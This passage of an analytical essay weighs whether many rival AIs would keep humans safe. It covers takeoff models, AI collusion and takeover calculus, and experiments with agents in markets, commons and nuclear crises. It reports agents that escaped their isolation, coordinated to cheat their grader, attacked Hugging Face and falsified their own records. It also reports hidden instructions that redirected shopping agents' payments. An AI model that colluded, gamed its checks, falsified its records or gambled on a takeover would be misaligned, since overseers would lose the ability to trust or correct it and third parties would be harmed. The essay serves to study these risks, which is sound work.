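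where the lag is how far the second AI's development trails the first's.

If the leader needs 30 days to prepare an attack, and a rival 15 days behind needs 3 days to prepare a defence, the rival is ready on day 18 and both survive. If the lag is 60 days and the attack takes 6, the leader wins long before the rival is ready. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein then allow for a few days' uncertainty in each figure, which puts the chance of a single winner at about 0.3 per cent in the first case and close to 100 per cent in the second.

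They think humans would be safer with several AIs, but their own model gives little reason to expect that several would survive. In their model, a single winner is certain if defence takes longer than attack or if the lag is longer than the attack. They tentatively argue that both conditions are fairly likely. In one illustration, someone who expects lags of months and attacks that take days puts the chance of a single winner at 92 per cent or more.

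Having more projects helps because it tends to shorten the lag between the first and second to reach the critical level. If three projects each reach that level at a random time within the same three years, the average lag is nine months. With eleven projects, it is three months.

In the model, the time an AI takes to become powerful enough to attack does not affect the outcome, because the leader and its rival both go through the same process. But faster AI would favour the leader if it shortened the time needed to prepare attacks and defences without shortening the rival's lag. Suppose a rival is 180 days behind, an attack takes 400 days to prepare and a defence takes 100. The rival is ready after 280 days and survives. If better AI makes both preparations ten times as fast, the attack is ready after 40 days and the defence after 190, so the leader can attack before the rival is ready.

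### Whether AI research could feed on itself

Takeoff speed is how quickly AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. A very fast takeoff could turn a small lead into a decisive one. Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth built the model of takeoff that Assadi considers the most sophisticated. They use it to examine whether AIs could keep improving AI software without more chips, which they call a software intelligence explosion.

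The answer depends on a number called *r*, which is how many times the efficiency of AI software doubles each time the total research effort so far doubles. Once AIs do all the research, software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips do twice as much research in a year. But the easiest improvements come first, so each doubling also takes more work than the one before. If *r* is 2, each doubling takes about 1.41 times as much work as the last and the AIs do the work twice as fast, so it takes only 0.71 times as long. In general, each doubling takes

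2<sup>1/*r* − 1</sup>

times as long as the one before. The table assumes that the first doubling takes a year.

| *r* | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Length of the fifth doubling | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 16 years | about 1,000 years |
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 3.3 years | 53 years |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1 year | 10 years |
| 1.5 | 0.79 | 5 months | 4.4 years |
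| 2.0 | 0.71 | 3 months | 3.3 years |

When *r* is above 1, progress keeps accelerating. The model then implies infinitely many doublings in a finite time, so it must break down at some point, but a lot could happen first. When *r* is below 1, progress slows even though the AIs keep improving.

Nobody knows whether the true value of *r* is above or below 1. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* gives estimates for computer vision, language models and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). These range from below 1 to above it, and the data on research effort are poor. Assadi most trusts an estimate from computer chess, because the researchers could count the changes programmers made to the chess engine Stockfish over time. It is also the lowest of the AI estimates he considers. Outside AI, *r* usually seems to be below 1, as with soybean yields, although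 estimates for semiconductors run from 2.5 to 5.

Assadi thinks there is about an even chance that *r* has been above 1 in recent AI research, but only a 5 to 10 per cent chance of an explosion, because past progress relied on growing supplies of chips and data. During an explosion there would be no time to build many more chips, and AIs would have to produce all the new data themselves. They could do this for chess, but not for subjects like geography that require observations of the outside world.

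The effect of the chip shortage depends on how well extra researchers can make up for it. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) measures this with the elasticity of substitution. Plenty of one input can largely make up for a shortage of the other only if the elasticity is above 1. If researchers and chips start out equally important and the elasticity is 0.5, even an unlimited supply of AI researchers would only double research output. At an elasticity of 2, a hundred times as many researchers would produce about thirty times as much. The paper's baseline estimate is above 1, which removes one obstacle to an intelligence explosion, but AI improvement would still have to outpace the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

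If an explosion did happen, it might be large but limited. Davidson's follow-up, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, gives a guess of about 60 per cent for the chance that it would pack more than three years of progress into less than one, and about 20 per cent for more than ten years. These figures assume an explosion happens, so they don't contradict Assadi's estimate. A three-year jump could still end the balance if rivals were only months behind when it began.

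### How fast the leaders are moving

The best public evidence on whether AI is already accelerating its own development comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, sent staff to work at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power and staff numbers, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

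METR estimated that scores on Anthropic's index of model capabilities had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as from March 2024 to then (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration.

This suggests that AI already makes a large difference to AI research, but it doesn't show that *r* is above 1. Humans still do the most important parts of the work, and the estimate covers well-specified tasks that may not represent the rest. The figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models are less tuned to the tests than other companies' models.

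METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) adds that Anthropic's July models may plausibly have crossed the company's early warning threshold, though METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. That is a reasonable precaution, but it leaves rivals and governments unsure how far ahead the company is.

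Faster progress makes any given lag more important. If every developer moves twice as fast as before, one that is six months behind is missing what used to be a year's progress. If only the leader speeds up, the gap itself grows. A leader moving 1.9 times as fast as before would gain, every year, an extra 0.9 years of progress at the old pace on a rival that hadn't sped up.

So far the leading developers have stayed within months of one another. But that comparison covers only released models, and METR's data from Anthropic included some unreleased ones. Differences in revenue could also separate the companies later. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, reports that OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. If two companies started with equal revenue and one grew 3.5-fold a year and the other tenfold, the faster would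 have nearly three times the other's revenue after one year and about eight times after two, and it would spend much of that revenue on computing power. Todd leaves open whether Anthropic can keep growing at that rate.

### If AIs combine

Several equally strong AIs might also stop being separate actors. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest several ways this could happen in their online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*. AIs that could read each other's workings might make promises that none could secretly intend to break. If their workings were too hard to read, they might redesign themselves to be easier to verify. They could also jointly build a successor that served a combination of their goals, or merge into one system to avoid the losses from competing.

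Humans couldn't easily join such a deal. An AI might offer to build a successor together with humans, but the humans would have to judge whether the proposed design would cheat them. Yudkowsky and Soares think it very unlikely that humans could tell. A mechanism that brought lasting peace among the AIs would then leave humans unable to play one AI off against another.

Assadi is more sceptical, and expects even very clever AIs to face hidden information and commitment problems, the obstacles that keep states from reaching bargains. Modern AIs are neural networks, whose workings are opaque even to the networks themselves. If an AI showed another AI all of its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, that may prove as little about its intentions as a brain scan would about a person's.

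Any party helping to build the joint successor, which Assadi calls a treaty bot, could hide a back door in it, and a less capable party might not know how to look for one. Suppose two AIs would get 40 each if they stayed separate and used many of their resources to guard against each other. A faithful successor would give each of them 50, and a corrupted one would give the victim nothing. An AI should agree to merge only if it thinks the chance of a hidden flaw that favours its partner is below 20 per cent. If guarding took fewer resources and left each with 48, that chance would have to be below 4 per cent. AIs that got along fairly well would therefore have less reason to merge than bitter rivals would.

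Assadi's doubts are strongest for AIs built on today's methods. If researchers learned to read neural networks reliably, AIs could use the technique to verify one another. But humans could use it too, and if they could see that an AI was planning to collude, they might not need a second AI to report it.

Copies of one model are the hardest AIs to rely on to check one another, since they start with the same training and perhaps the same goals, and may cooperate without needing an agreement. If copies that share a goal count as one decision-maker, a million agents built on three models might amount to three actors, even if they worked for thousands of companies. Copies can still conflict when their instructions differ, for example if opposing firms in a lawsuit use the same model. It is unclear whether those instructions would still divide them if they had a common interest in escaping human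 control.

### What AIs have done so far

Economists have for years studied one kind of AI collusion, between programs that set prices. In 2020, Emilio Calvano and colleagues published experiments in which two simple learning programs competed as sellers in a simulated market. The programs couldn't communicate and weren't told to collude. After many thousands of rounds, they usually settled on prices well above the competitive level and made much of the extra profit that a monopoly would have made. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other responded by cutting its own, and both then gradually raised their prices again. The extra profit was smaller with three or four sellers, but it didn't disappear. Sara Fish and colleagues later found that large language models could also keep prices high when asked to set them.

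These experiments are important because the programs were rivals that earned their own profits and learned separately, yet they reached an arrangement that hurt their customers. But a market that repeats thousands of times, with prices that everyone can see, has some of the features that Drexler expects to make collusion easy. It also gives each seller a simple way to punish the other for breaking the arrangement, whereas an AI that helped a rival seize power might have no chance to punish it afterwards.

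The largest known case of unauthorised cooperation among AI agents happened at OpenAI in July 2026. The company had launched tens of thousands of agents, running on several of its models, in a test of hacking ability, and had meant to keep them isolated. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how some of them discovered they could leave messages for one another through a shared software store. More than 50 agents joined in within a few hours of the first message on what became the main message board. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had gone on to attack Hugging Face, an outside company that hosts AI models.

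Because of unintended faults in the test, many of the agents had tasks they could not complete honestly, so they wanted a way to cheat the program that marked their work. The attack seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how that program worked. The same program marked all the agents' work, so a method that fooled it for one agent might help the others.

The agents organised themselves. One became a coordinator and, while active, sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board. Others passed on parts of their work, and in a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work traceable to the coordinator. The agents also developed conventions for claiming tasks and stopping one another's actions. Some risked failing their own tasks to run experiments whose results would be useful to the rest.

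This last finding counts against schemes that rely on rewarding informers. The earlier calculation assumed that each AI cared only about its own share, but some of these agents accepted personal risk for the group. They also looked for ways to falsify records of their own actions. METR found that about 7 per cent of the records it evaluated contained false passages, all of them small. An AI that polices others by reading their records could miss what such passages conceal.

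But the incident is much weaker evidence about rival systems. All the agents came from one developer, were doing the same kind of test and stood to gain from the same trick. An AI belonging to a competitor, or one whose job was to protect Hugging Face, would have had a different interest. The 1,200 were also at most 6 per cent of the agents that OpenAI launched, and it is unclear how many of the rest would have joined if they had found the board. METR's investigators spent only six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents, which were often unreliable, to analyse the records.

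The incident also does not refute Drexler, because few of his conditions were met. The agents were similar, shared a place to store what they learned, and could see what the others were doing. But the incident does show how easily one of those conditions, isolation, can fail in practice. OpenAI had intended to isolate the agents but accidentally left a channel open in a system normally used to deliver software. Engineers who relied on isolation to prevent collusion would have to find every such channel before the AIs did.

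### When one attacker is enough

Even if most AIs remained separate and well-behaved, they could protect humans only from attacks they could stop. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein take cyberattacks as an example. An attacker needs only one weakness that the defender has not found and fixed. When neither side has looked very hard, they will probably have found different weaknesses, so the attacker gets in.

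More effort by both sides eventually favours the defender. Suppose a network has 20 weaknesses, each side has the same chance of finding any one of them, and the defender fixes whatever it finds before the attack. If both sides search hard enough, the defender will probably have fixed nearly all the weaknesses by the time the attack comes.

| Chance that each side finds a given weakness | Chance that the attacker finds at least one that remains |
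|---|---|
| 1% | 18% |
| 10% | 85% |
| 50% | 99.7% |
| 90% | 85% |
| 99% | 18% |
| 99.9% | 2% |

Better AI first makes the network much less safe and then much safer, even though attacker and defender improve equally. The good AIs in LeCun's argument might therefore lose often before they eventually win. The defender also has to install its repairs in time, and while an AI can find a flaw in hospital software in minutes, the hospital may take months to update its machines.

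Not every kind of attack follows this pattern. A network has a limited number of weaknesses, so defenders can hope to find nearly all of them. There may be no such limit on the diseases an AI could design, and defenders would have to produce and distribute a vaccine for each while the disease was already spreading. In that case, better AI might help attackers more than defenders, no matter how many AIs were defending.

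How well AIs can protect humans by checking one another depends most on whether the victims can recover. If an AI steals money, other AIs can trace it, return it and punish the thief. They can't bring back people whom an attack has killed, and punishment won't deter an AI that expects deletion anyway. If 1,000 powerful AIs each had a 0.1 per cent chance per year of attempting an attack that would destroy humanity, and the others stopped 99 per cent of attempts, the risk would be about 1 per cent a year, or about 26 per cent over 30 years. Keeping the total below 1 per cent would require them to stop about 99.97 per cent. Adding another 1,000 AIs of the same kind would double the number of attempts, so it would make humans safer only if it also more than halved the share that succeeded.

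If each new AI has a 10 per cent chance of being friendly, at least one of twenty is very likely to be friendly, but at least one is also nearly certain to be unfriendly. The unfriendly one matters more if a single AI can do irreparable harm, which partly reverses the argument for having several AIs. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's case for a multipolar world is strongest where destroying humanity takes a coalition and a single AI can raise the alarm.

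Drexler proposes letting the defenders move first. Humans could use closely supervised AIs to plan attacks in exercises and design protection against those attacks, with far more resources than any later attacker would have. In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model, a defence that is complete before the first dangerous AI appears works however long the lag is. The defenders would then have to strengthen computer networks, stockpile medical supplies and control access to dangerous equipment before they knew which attack was coming.

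Yudkowsky objects that AIs safe enough to supervise may be too weak to change the world before less careful developers build stronger ones, perhaps six months later. Drexler thinks such AIs could be very good at engineering and planning even if each had only a narrow task and limited time. How much protection they could provide depends on how long humans have to build it. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck to prevent Anthropic's progress from accelerating further over the next year.

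## Whether stability needs actors with human values

Trade, property rules and rival AIs can restrain an AI only by changing what it stands to gain or lose. Critics object that among humans, these forces have never had to work by incentives alone. People keep many promises that nobody could enforce, because they would feel guilty breaking them. Some will spend their own money to punish a cheat. Most care a little about strangers, and most want things like health and family, which they can have without taking everything from everyone else. An AI might have none of these motives, in which case institutions that have only governed humans might fail.

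The theory behind this objection comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), which argues that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so greater intelligence alone wouldn't make an AI kind. Yudkowsky wrote in 2008 that an AI need not hate people to destroy them, because "you are made out of atoms which it can use for something else". In a series of essays from 2024, Carlsmith suggests that if small differences in values become dangerous once an AI has enormous power, the differences between one person and another might become dangerous too. In that case, peace among humans depends partly on nobody ever having had that much power, which is an argument for countervailing power as well as for shared values.

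Even slight concern for others can prevent a lot of harm, because victims often lose far more than the taker gains. Suppose someone would gain 1 by seizing a family's home and the family would lose 50. If the taker gives the family's loss 3 per cent of the weight of their own, they will leave the home alone. By Yudkowsky's figures, an AI that spared the Earth's sunlight would give up about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's energy. An AI would therefore spare it if human survival had a billionth of the total weight in its values, but if human survival had no weight, the AI would need some other reason to do so.

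Guilt and habit also keep people from looking for chances to cheat. Suppose an employee has 1,000 chances a year to steal from their employer, and ten would be worth taking despite the risk of discovery. Someone who never thinks about stealing would miss all ten, while an AI that checked every chance would take them. A firm's security may depend on staff who don't check. But the habit of not checking may depend on cheating rarely being worthwhile. Plenty of students who would never have hired someone to write their essays began using chatbots once that was easy and seldom detected.

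### How people treat strangers and cheats

Experiments suggest how much human cooperation depends on these motives. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or refuses. If the second refuses, neither gets anything. A purely selfish player would accept any offer above zero, so a selfish proposer who expected this would offer almost nothing.

Joseph Henrich and colleagues ran the game in 15 small-scale societies and published the first results in 2001. Average offers ranged from about 26 per cent of the money among the Machiguenga of Peru to 58 per cent among the whale hunters of Lamalera in Indonesia. The selfish model's predictions did not match people's behaviour in any of the societies. Offers tended to be higher where people traded more in markets and where their livelihood depended more on cooperating with people outside the family.

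Both sides can cite this result, because it shows that ordinary people bring a sense of fairness to a deal but that this sense varies widely with how they live. If people learn fairness by trading in markets, AIs that trade might learn something like it. But it may instead be that fair-minded societies find it easier to build markets, and comparing societies can't distinguish between these explanations.

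A selfish player can also have good reason to be fair to people who would refuse an insulting offer. Suppose the sum to be split is 100, half of all people would refuse 20, and one in twenty would refuse 40. Offering 20 earns the proposer 40 on average, and offering 40 earns 57. An AI with no sense of fairness would therefore offer 40 as long as humans could refuse, and nothing if they couldn't.

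A person who refuses an unfair offer or punishes a cheat gives something up to do it. In an experiment that Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter published in 2002, 240 students played in groups of four. Each received 20 units of money and could keep them or put them into a common fund, which paid every member 0.4 units for each unit in it. If all four contributed everything, each ended with 32. A member who kept all 20 while the others contributed everything ended with 44.

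In some rounds, players could pay 1 unit to take 3 from another member. If three contributors each spend 2 units on punishing the free rider, the free rider ends with 26 and would have done better to contribute. The groups changed every round and nobody met the same person twice, so punishment could never bring the punisher a later reward. Even so, 84 per cent of the students punished someone at least once. About 39 per cent contributed everything they had in the last round with punishment, while about 59 per cent contributed nothing in the last round without it.

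A purely selfish AI would not have punished anyone in that experiment. This matters most for the idea that AIs would police one another, since stopping a thief uses the enforcer's own resources but benefits everyone. But AIs might rarely deal with strangers they will never meet again. They could keep perfect records and share them, so that an AI known for tolerating theft would attract thieves. An AI that runs many copies with the same goal also has more to gain from deterrence. If punishing a thief takes 10 units of resources and saves each potential victim 0.05 units, a lone AI would lose by doing it, but one with 1,000 copies would save 50 units.

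The human inclination to punish does not always help either. When Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Gächter repeated the experiment in 16 cities around the world, people in some cities also punished the most generous contributors, and the option to punish increased cooperation much less there.

### Cooperation without goodwill

Assadi draws on the anthropologist Christopher Boehm to argue that modern property rights owe little to human nature. Boehm described hunter-gatherer bands in which a successful hunter had to give the meat to the group. Assadi says the bands enforced this with ridicule and ostracism, and occasionally ambushed and killed skilled hunters who were too stingy. No such band tolerated anything like the inequality that every large modern society accepts. He reasons that if people with the same evolved instincts can live under such different rules, secure property must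 come mainly from the need to coordinate.

This is a good argument against the idea that humans respect property by instinct. It is a weaker argument that human motives are unimportant, because the bands relied on members who resented selfishness enough to risk their lives attacking a skilled big-game hunter. The bands also had to be able to win, since a hunter whom the whole band couldn't overpower would have kept the meat.

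Economists have found that some institutions can work well while requiring little of the people who use them. In *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, Gode and Sunder (1993) replaced human traders with programs that made random bids and offers in a double auction, a market where buyers and sellers both call out prices and trade when the prices match. The only restriction was that a program could not pay more for a good than it was worth to that program or sell it for less than it cost. This restriction was enough to bring the market's efficiency close to 100 per cent, meaning that the traders together gained nearly as much as they could.

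Suppose three buyers value a good at 10, 8 and 4, and three sellers can supply it at costs of 3, 5 and 9. The largest possible total gain is 10, which comes from matching the buyer at 10 with the seller at 3 and the buyer at 8 with the seller at 5. Random matching could instead pair the buyer at 10 with the seller at 9, the buyer at 8 with the seller at 5 and the buyer at 4 with the seller at 3. Nobody would make a loss, but the total gain would be only 5. A double auction makes such matches less likely, because buyers who value the good more tend to bid more and sellers with lower costs tend to ask less.

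In the original experiment, traders could keep replacing their random offers with new ones. *Zero-Intelligence Trading without Resampling* removes that assumption and finds that avoiding losses is no longer enough to make the market efficient. The double auction still does better than the other step-by-step trading rules it considers, and traders who learn do much better than those who make random offers.

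For AIs, the more important limit is that no trader in these markets could steal. The researchers gave the programs no way to avoid paying or delivering. The results with random traders therefore show that a market can work without wisdom or kindness once something else guarantees honest exchange, but not that powerful traders would submit to that guarantee.

Corporations come closer to being self-interested actors with real power. A company feels no guilt, yet most companies pay their suppliers. But the people who run a company can feel guilty, leak documents or go to prison, and the company is subject to a more powerful state. When the East India Company had its own army and ruled Bengal, it kept collecting taxes through the famine of 1770. Companies are also less trustworthy when they are close to bankruptcy. Limited liability means that the owners can't lose more than they have invested,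 so once that money is nearly gone, they have little more to lose from a risky bet.

### Goals that make an actor gamble

An AI could have very few human values and still be safe to live beside if it would rather keep a secure share of resources than risk that share for a chance at everything. Some goals rule this out. Assadi accepts that nobody could bargain with an AI that wanted what the serial killer Jeffrey Dahmer wanted. For most other goals, much depends on how the AI values additional resources.

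Suppose an AI can either keep 10 per cent of all resources for certain or attempt a takeover that has a 20 per cent chance of winning everything and otherwise leaves it with nothing. If the value it places on resources is proportional to their amount, the safe share is worth 0.10 and the gamble 0.20, so it attacks. If the value rises with the square root of the amount, the safe share is worth about 0.32 and the gamble is still worth 0.20, so it does not attack.

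| How the AI values resources | Value of a certain 10% | Value of a 20% chance of everything | Chance of success above which it attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to the amount | 0.10 | 0.20 | 10% |
| By the square root | 0.32 | 0.20 | 32% |
| By the fourth root | 0.56 | 0.20 | 56% |
| Up to 10% of the total, and nothing beyond that | 1.00 | 0.20 | no chance is high enough |

The difference also determines how much everyone else would have to give up for peace. An AI with a 20 per cent chance of taking over will accept peace in return for a fifth of all resources if it values resources in proportion to their amount, but for only 4 per cent if it values them by the square root of the amount. If five AIs each had that chance, satisfying them would take all resources in the first case but only a fifth in the second, leaving 80 per cent for humans.

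Assadi's paperclip-making AI, which weighs a revolt against earning an honest living, is of the difficult kind. He says it would adjust for risk, but an AI that simply counts paperclips would adjust only for the odds. If resources turn into paperclips at a constant rate, it would give up a guaranteed 10 per cent of all resources for an 11 per cent chance of getting everything. People rarely make such bets with all they own, because a second house matters less to them than the first.

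Diminishing returns protect others only while a takeover is risky. An AI that values resources at the square root of the share it holds, and holds 1 per cent, will attack once its chance of success is above 10 per cent, so even a cautious AI is dangerous while it owns little. An AI that needs only a fixed amount might still seize more to protect it. For example, if its chance of achieving its goal is 99 per cent in peace and 99.9 per cent after a successful takeover, attempting a takeover that is 99.95 per cent likely to succeed improves its overall chance.

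If AIs vary, a large group is likely to include at least one that gambles, which brings back the problem of the single attacker. The others would have strong reasons to stop it, since its gamble would also put their safe shares at risk. Cautious AIs could therefore be good allies for humans even if they didn't care about humans at all.

If developers could choose an AI's attitude to risk, they might find caution easier to instil than a full set of human values, but they would have trouble testing for it. An AI with $1 million would accept a 50/50 bet to win $110 or lose $100 whether it valued wealth in proportion to the amount or by its square root. The two kinds of AI would behave alike until the stakes were a large part of what they owned, and no developer would want to run a test with real stakes that large.

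### AI agents that buy and sell

Researchers can at least observe how current AI agents treat one another when the stakes are small. The most detailed market experiment is Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), which simulated a market where some agents shopped for customers and others sold for restaurants or building contractors. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses. A customer gained only if an order included everything they had asked for, and the gain was the order's value to them minus the price.

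When the shopping agents received a list of the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the best possible result for customers. With an ordinary search tool, the leading models still did better than an agent that picked the cheapest matching menu without knowing about amenities such as parking. But when the number of search results rose from three to 100, customers' gains fell by 4 per cent with GPT-4o and by 65 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4.

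The agents also bought too hastily. They accepted the first offer they received 60 to 100 per cent of the time, depending on the model, which gave businesses far more reason to answer quickly than to improve their food or lower their prices. Hidden instructions in a business's description often made GPT-4o and two smaller models send all their payments to that business, and false claims, such as fake awards, also led them to buy from it more often. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of these tricks.

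Bansal and colleagues attribute the customers' losses to agents' mistakes, not to agents with aims of their own. The agents could only search, exchange messages, make offers and pay. None could rob another, as in the market with random traders, so the experiment tests competence much more than honesty. The market also had no memory, so agents couldn't build a reputation or learn whom to avoid.

In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, Claude agents bought and sold belongings for the company's staff, including a snowboard and a bag of ping-pong balls, and the staff then exchanged the items in person. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. ForkLog's *Anthropic tests an AI agent marketplace* reports that the company ran four versions of the market without telling the participants. In two of them, it randomly gave each person either Claude Opus 4.5, then its strongest model, or the weaker Claude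 Haiku 4.5.

People with the stronger model got better prices. For the same item, Opus earned sellers $2.68 more on average and saved buyers $2.45, according to VPNCentral's *Claude AI Agents Closed 186 Deals in Anthropic Marketplace Experiment*. Each advantage was more than a tenth of the average deal, which was about $22. The same broken folding bicycle sold for $65 with Opus and $38 with Haiku, the weaker model. Both models came from the same company and presumably had similar values, so similar values did not stop the stronger bargainer from taking more. The colleagues also had to face each other at work afterwards, which gave them a strong reason to hand over what they had sold.

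Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the opposite problem, an agent that was too nice. A version of Claude ran a small shop in the company's office and lost money, partly because employees talked it into selling tungsten cubes well below cost. The Decoder reports that the shop later became profitable with better software and more bureaucracy, although people could still manipulate the agent. The improvement supports those who trust procedures, though in this case the procedures had to protect the AI from humans rather than the reverse.

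### AI agents that share a resource

Agents can harm one another more easily when they share resources. Each user of a shared, renewable resource such as a fishery gains by taking more today, but together the users can ruin it. *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024) introduced GovSim, a simulation that puts language models in this position. Most of the models tested never sustained the resource, and the best did so in fewer than 54 per cent of runs. Groups did better when the agents could talk to one another.

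Later studies suggest that many such failures come from poor planning, not selfishness alone. In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) tested small or mid-range models from OpenAI, Google and xAI. They gave four copies of the same model a shared energy reserve and told each copy to maintain its own electricity supply. The copies couldn't communicate. All three models preserved the reserve when it could renew itself fast enough to meet demand. When demand was 20 per cent above the fastest rate of renewal, the copies' early requests averaged 1.21 times that rate, and within five to seven rounds the reserve had fallen below the level at which it renewed itself fastest.

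Completely self-interested users with a discount factor of 0.95 per round would, by the paper's calculation, have kept the reserve going. The models behaved like much more impatient users and damaged their own future supply. In this experiment, an AI with no concern for others but better foresight would have been better for the other users than these models were.

Unequal power makes the failures much worse. Borah (2026), in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, had four agents draw on a pool of $120 for up to 12 rounds. Whatever they left doubled after each round, up to the original $120. Five of the six models in the main results kept the pool going in every run when all four agents had equal power. In another version, one agent was a king who chose last and could take everything that remained. In that version, only GPT-4o kept the pool going in every run, o3 did so in two of five runs, and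 the other four models never did. Across all 11 models in the study, adding a dominant agent lowered the survival rate by up to 87 per cent.

The kings mostly ruined themselves too. Each agent earned a third of what it took plus a quarter of what remained in the pool. Suppose the three subjects take $15 each and leave $75. A king who also takes $15 earns 5 from that and 15 from the remaining $60, for a total of 20, and the pool recovers to $120. Over 12 rounds, the king earns 240. A king who takes all $75 earns 25 and ends the game. GPT-4o-mini took 96 per cent of what its subjects left and ended the game in the first round.

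Olson's stationary bandit protects his subjects because he understands what their future output is worth to him. These kings had the same interest but mostly failed to act on it. In the runs that lasted, the kings played by GPT-4o and o3 took little until the last round and then took a large share, as Olson would expect of a ruler who knew his reign was ending. The exact percentages deserve little weight because each setting had only five runs and several of the models were older, but the direction of the results is clear enough.

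In the newest of these studies, *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), five agents run a fishery, write their own laws as short computer programs and vote on them. The laws can fine members, move resources between them or expel someone. In one setting the fishery can only just support all five agents, and in another it can't. The agents wrote laws that would have saved the group, including laws to expel members, but voted those laws down. They raised ethical concerns throughout, and giving them more time to reason helped only partly.

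Those scruples were bad for the simulated fishery, but they are close to what humans would need from AIs once human work was no longer worth human upkeep. A group of AIs without such scruples might pass the law and expel whoever contributed least. Experimenters in the study could also steer the agents' willingness to sacrifice one another, so whoever trains or instructs such agents may be able to remove the scruples.

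### AI agents in a crisis

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers through 21 simulated crises, 329 turns in all. On each turn, both sides announced what they intended to do and then chose, without seeing the other's choice, from 30 options that ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The simulation occasionally replaced a choice with a more violent one, and only the side whose choice was replaced knew it was an accident.

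At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. No model chose any of the eight concession options, even when it was losing. Nuclear threats and strikes led the opponent to step back only about a quarter of the time. All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once, and the accident rule caused the other two by escalating GPT-5.2's already extreme choices.

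GPT-5.2 won none of its games without a deadline, because opponents learned that it would hold back, but it won 75 per cent of those with a deadline, because it escalated sharply as defeat approached. In theory, a known last round destroys cooperation for much the same reason. Payne notes that the games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so time pressure may not explain the whole difference.

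His results also give reason to be wary of trust built through small deals. At low levels of conflict, Claude did what it had announced 84 per cent of the time. At middle levels, it went further than it had announced 70 per cent of the time, and its opponents didn't adjust. A record of honouring 1,000 small contracts shows how an AI behaves when little is at stake, but Salib and Goldstein need that record to be evidence of how it would behave when it could win everything.

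Similar values did not guarantee peace either. Two copies of Claude, with identical training, reached nuclear use by the fourth turn. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played 40 turns without going beyond nuclear posturing. These were single games, but they suggest that the players' particular values and roles can matter more than whether their values match.

A much larger study found more restraint. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to choose a course of action in 151 scenarios and collected about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, every model chose to use nuclear weapons less than 2 per cent of the time, although threats made up 8 to 22 per cent of answers. GPT-5.2 was tested in both studies, so the format probably explains much of the difference. A single multiple-choice question puts less pressure on a model than a long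 contest that must have a winner.

The answers were also inconsistent. When the researchers asked exactly the same question about escalation five times, all five answers agreed only 43 per cent of the time. Models chose nuclear threats or strikes in 31 per cent of answers when they advised North Korea and 10 per cent when they advised the United States. Jensen and colleagues had no human answers for comparison, and they point out that some differences between countries may reflect real military doctrine.

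The most relevant test for human security is one where the other side is helpless. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, asked nine models to advise a nuclear power in the last round of a strategy game. The opponent had no nuclear weapons and couldn't retaliate, and a launch guaranteed victory. In one version, the model's side was already certain to win without launching. The instructions never mentioned civilians or ethics.

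No incentive protected the opponent here, and six of the nine models launched in more than half of their English runs even when they were already certain to win. Claude Opus 4.6 never did. Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 per cent of runs in English and in none in Japanese. In a follow-up with all instructions in English, Sonnet launched in 93 per cent of runs when told to reason in English and 37 per cent when told to reason in Japanese. In the original English runs, Sonnet launched in 1 of the 13 runs where its reasoning included moral words and 11 of the 17 where it didn't.

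This result is the clearest support in these experiments for the view that values matter when power is very unequal. It is far from proof of what the same models would do with real weapons, because Touchent presented the decision as a move in an academic game and told the models that their leaders expected them to win. A human player might well have launched too under those conditions.

### What models trained on human writing can show

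All these models learned from enormous amounts of human writing, so they are poor examples of the alien minds that Bostrom and Yudkowsky describe. Assadi thinks that most leading models have values closer to his own than the average person does. If so, the agents' behavior doesn't show that AIs without human values would also trade honestly or refuse to expel a weak member, or that alien values lead to war. Payne suggests that the models' readiness to use tactical nuclear weapons may come from the writing of Cold War strategists, who treated such weapons as usable.

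The models also had nothing of their own at stake. An agent in these simulations pursues whatever goal its instructions give it, and its winnings disappear when the run ends. None of the experiments measures how a system with a lasting goal and real property would choose between keeping a secure share and gambling for everything. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were trying to get something they wanted, but that was only a higher score on a test.

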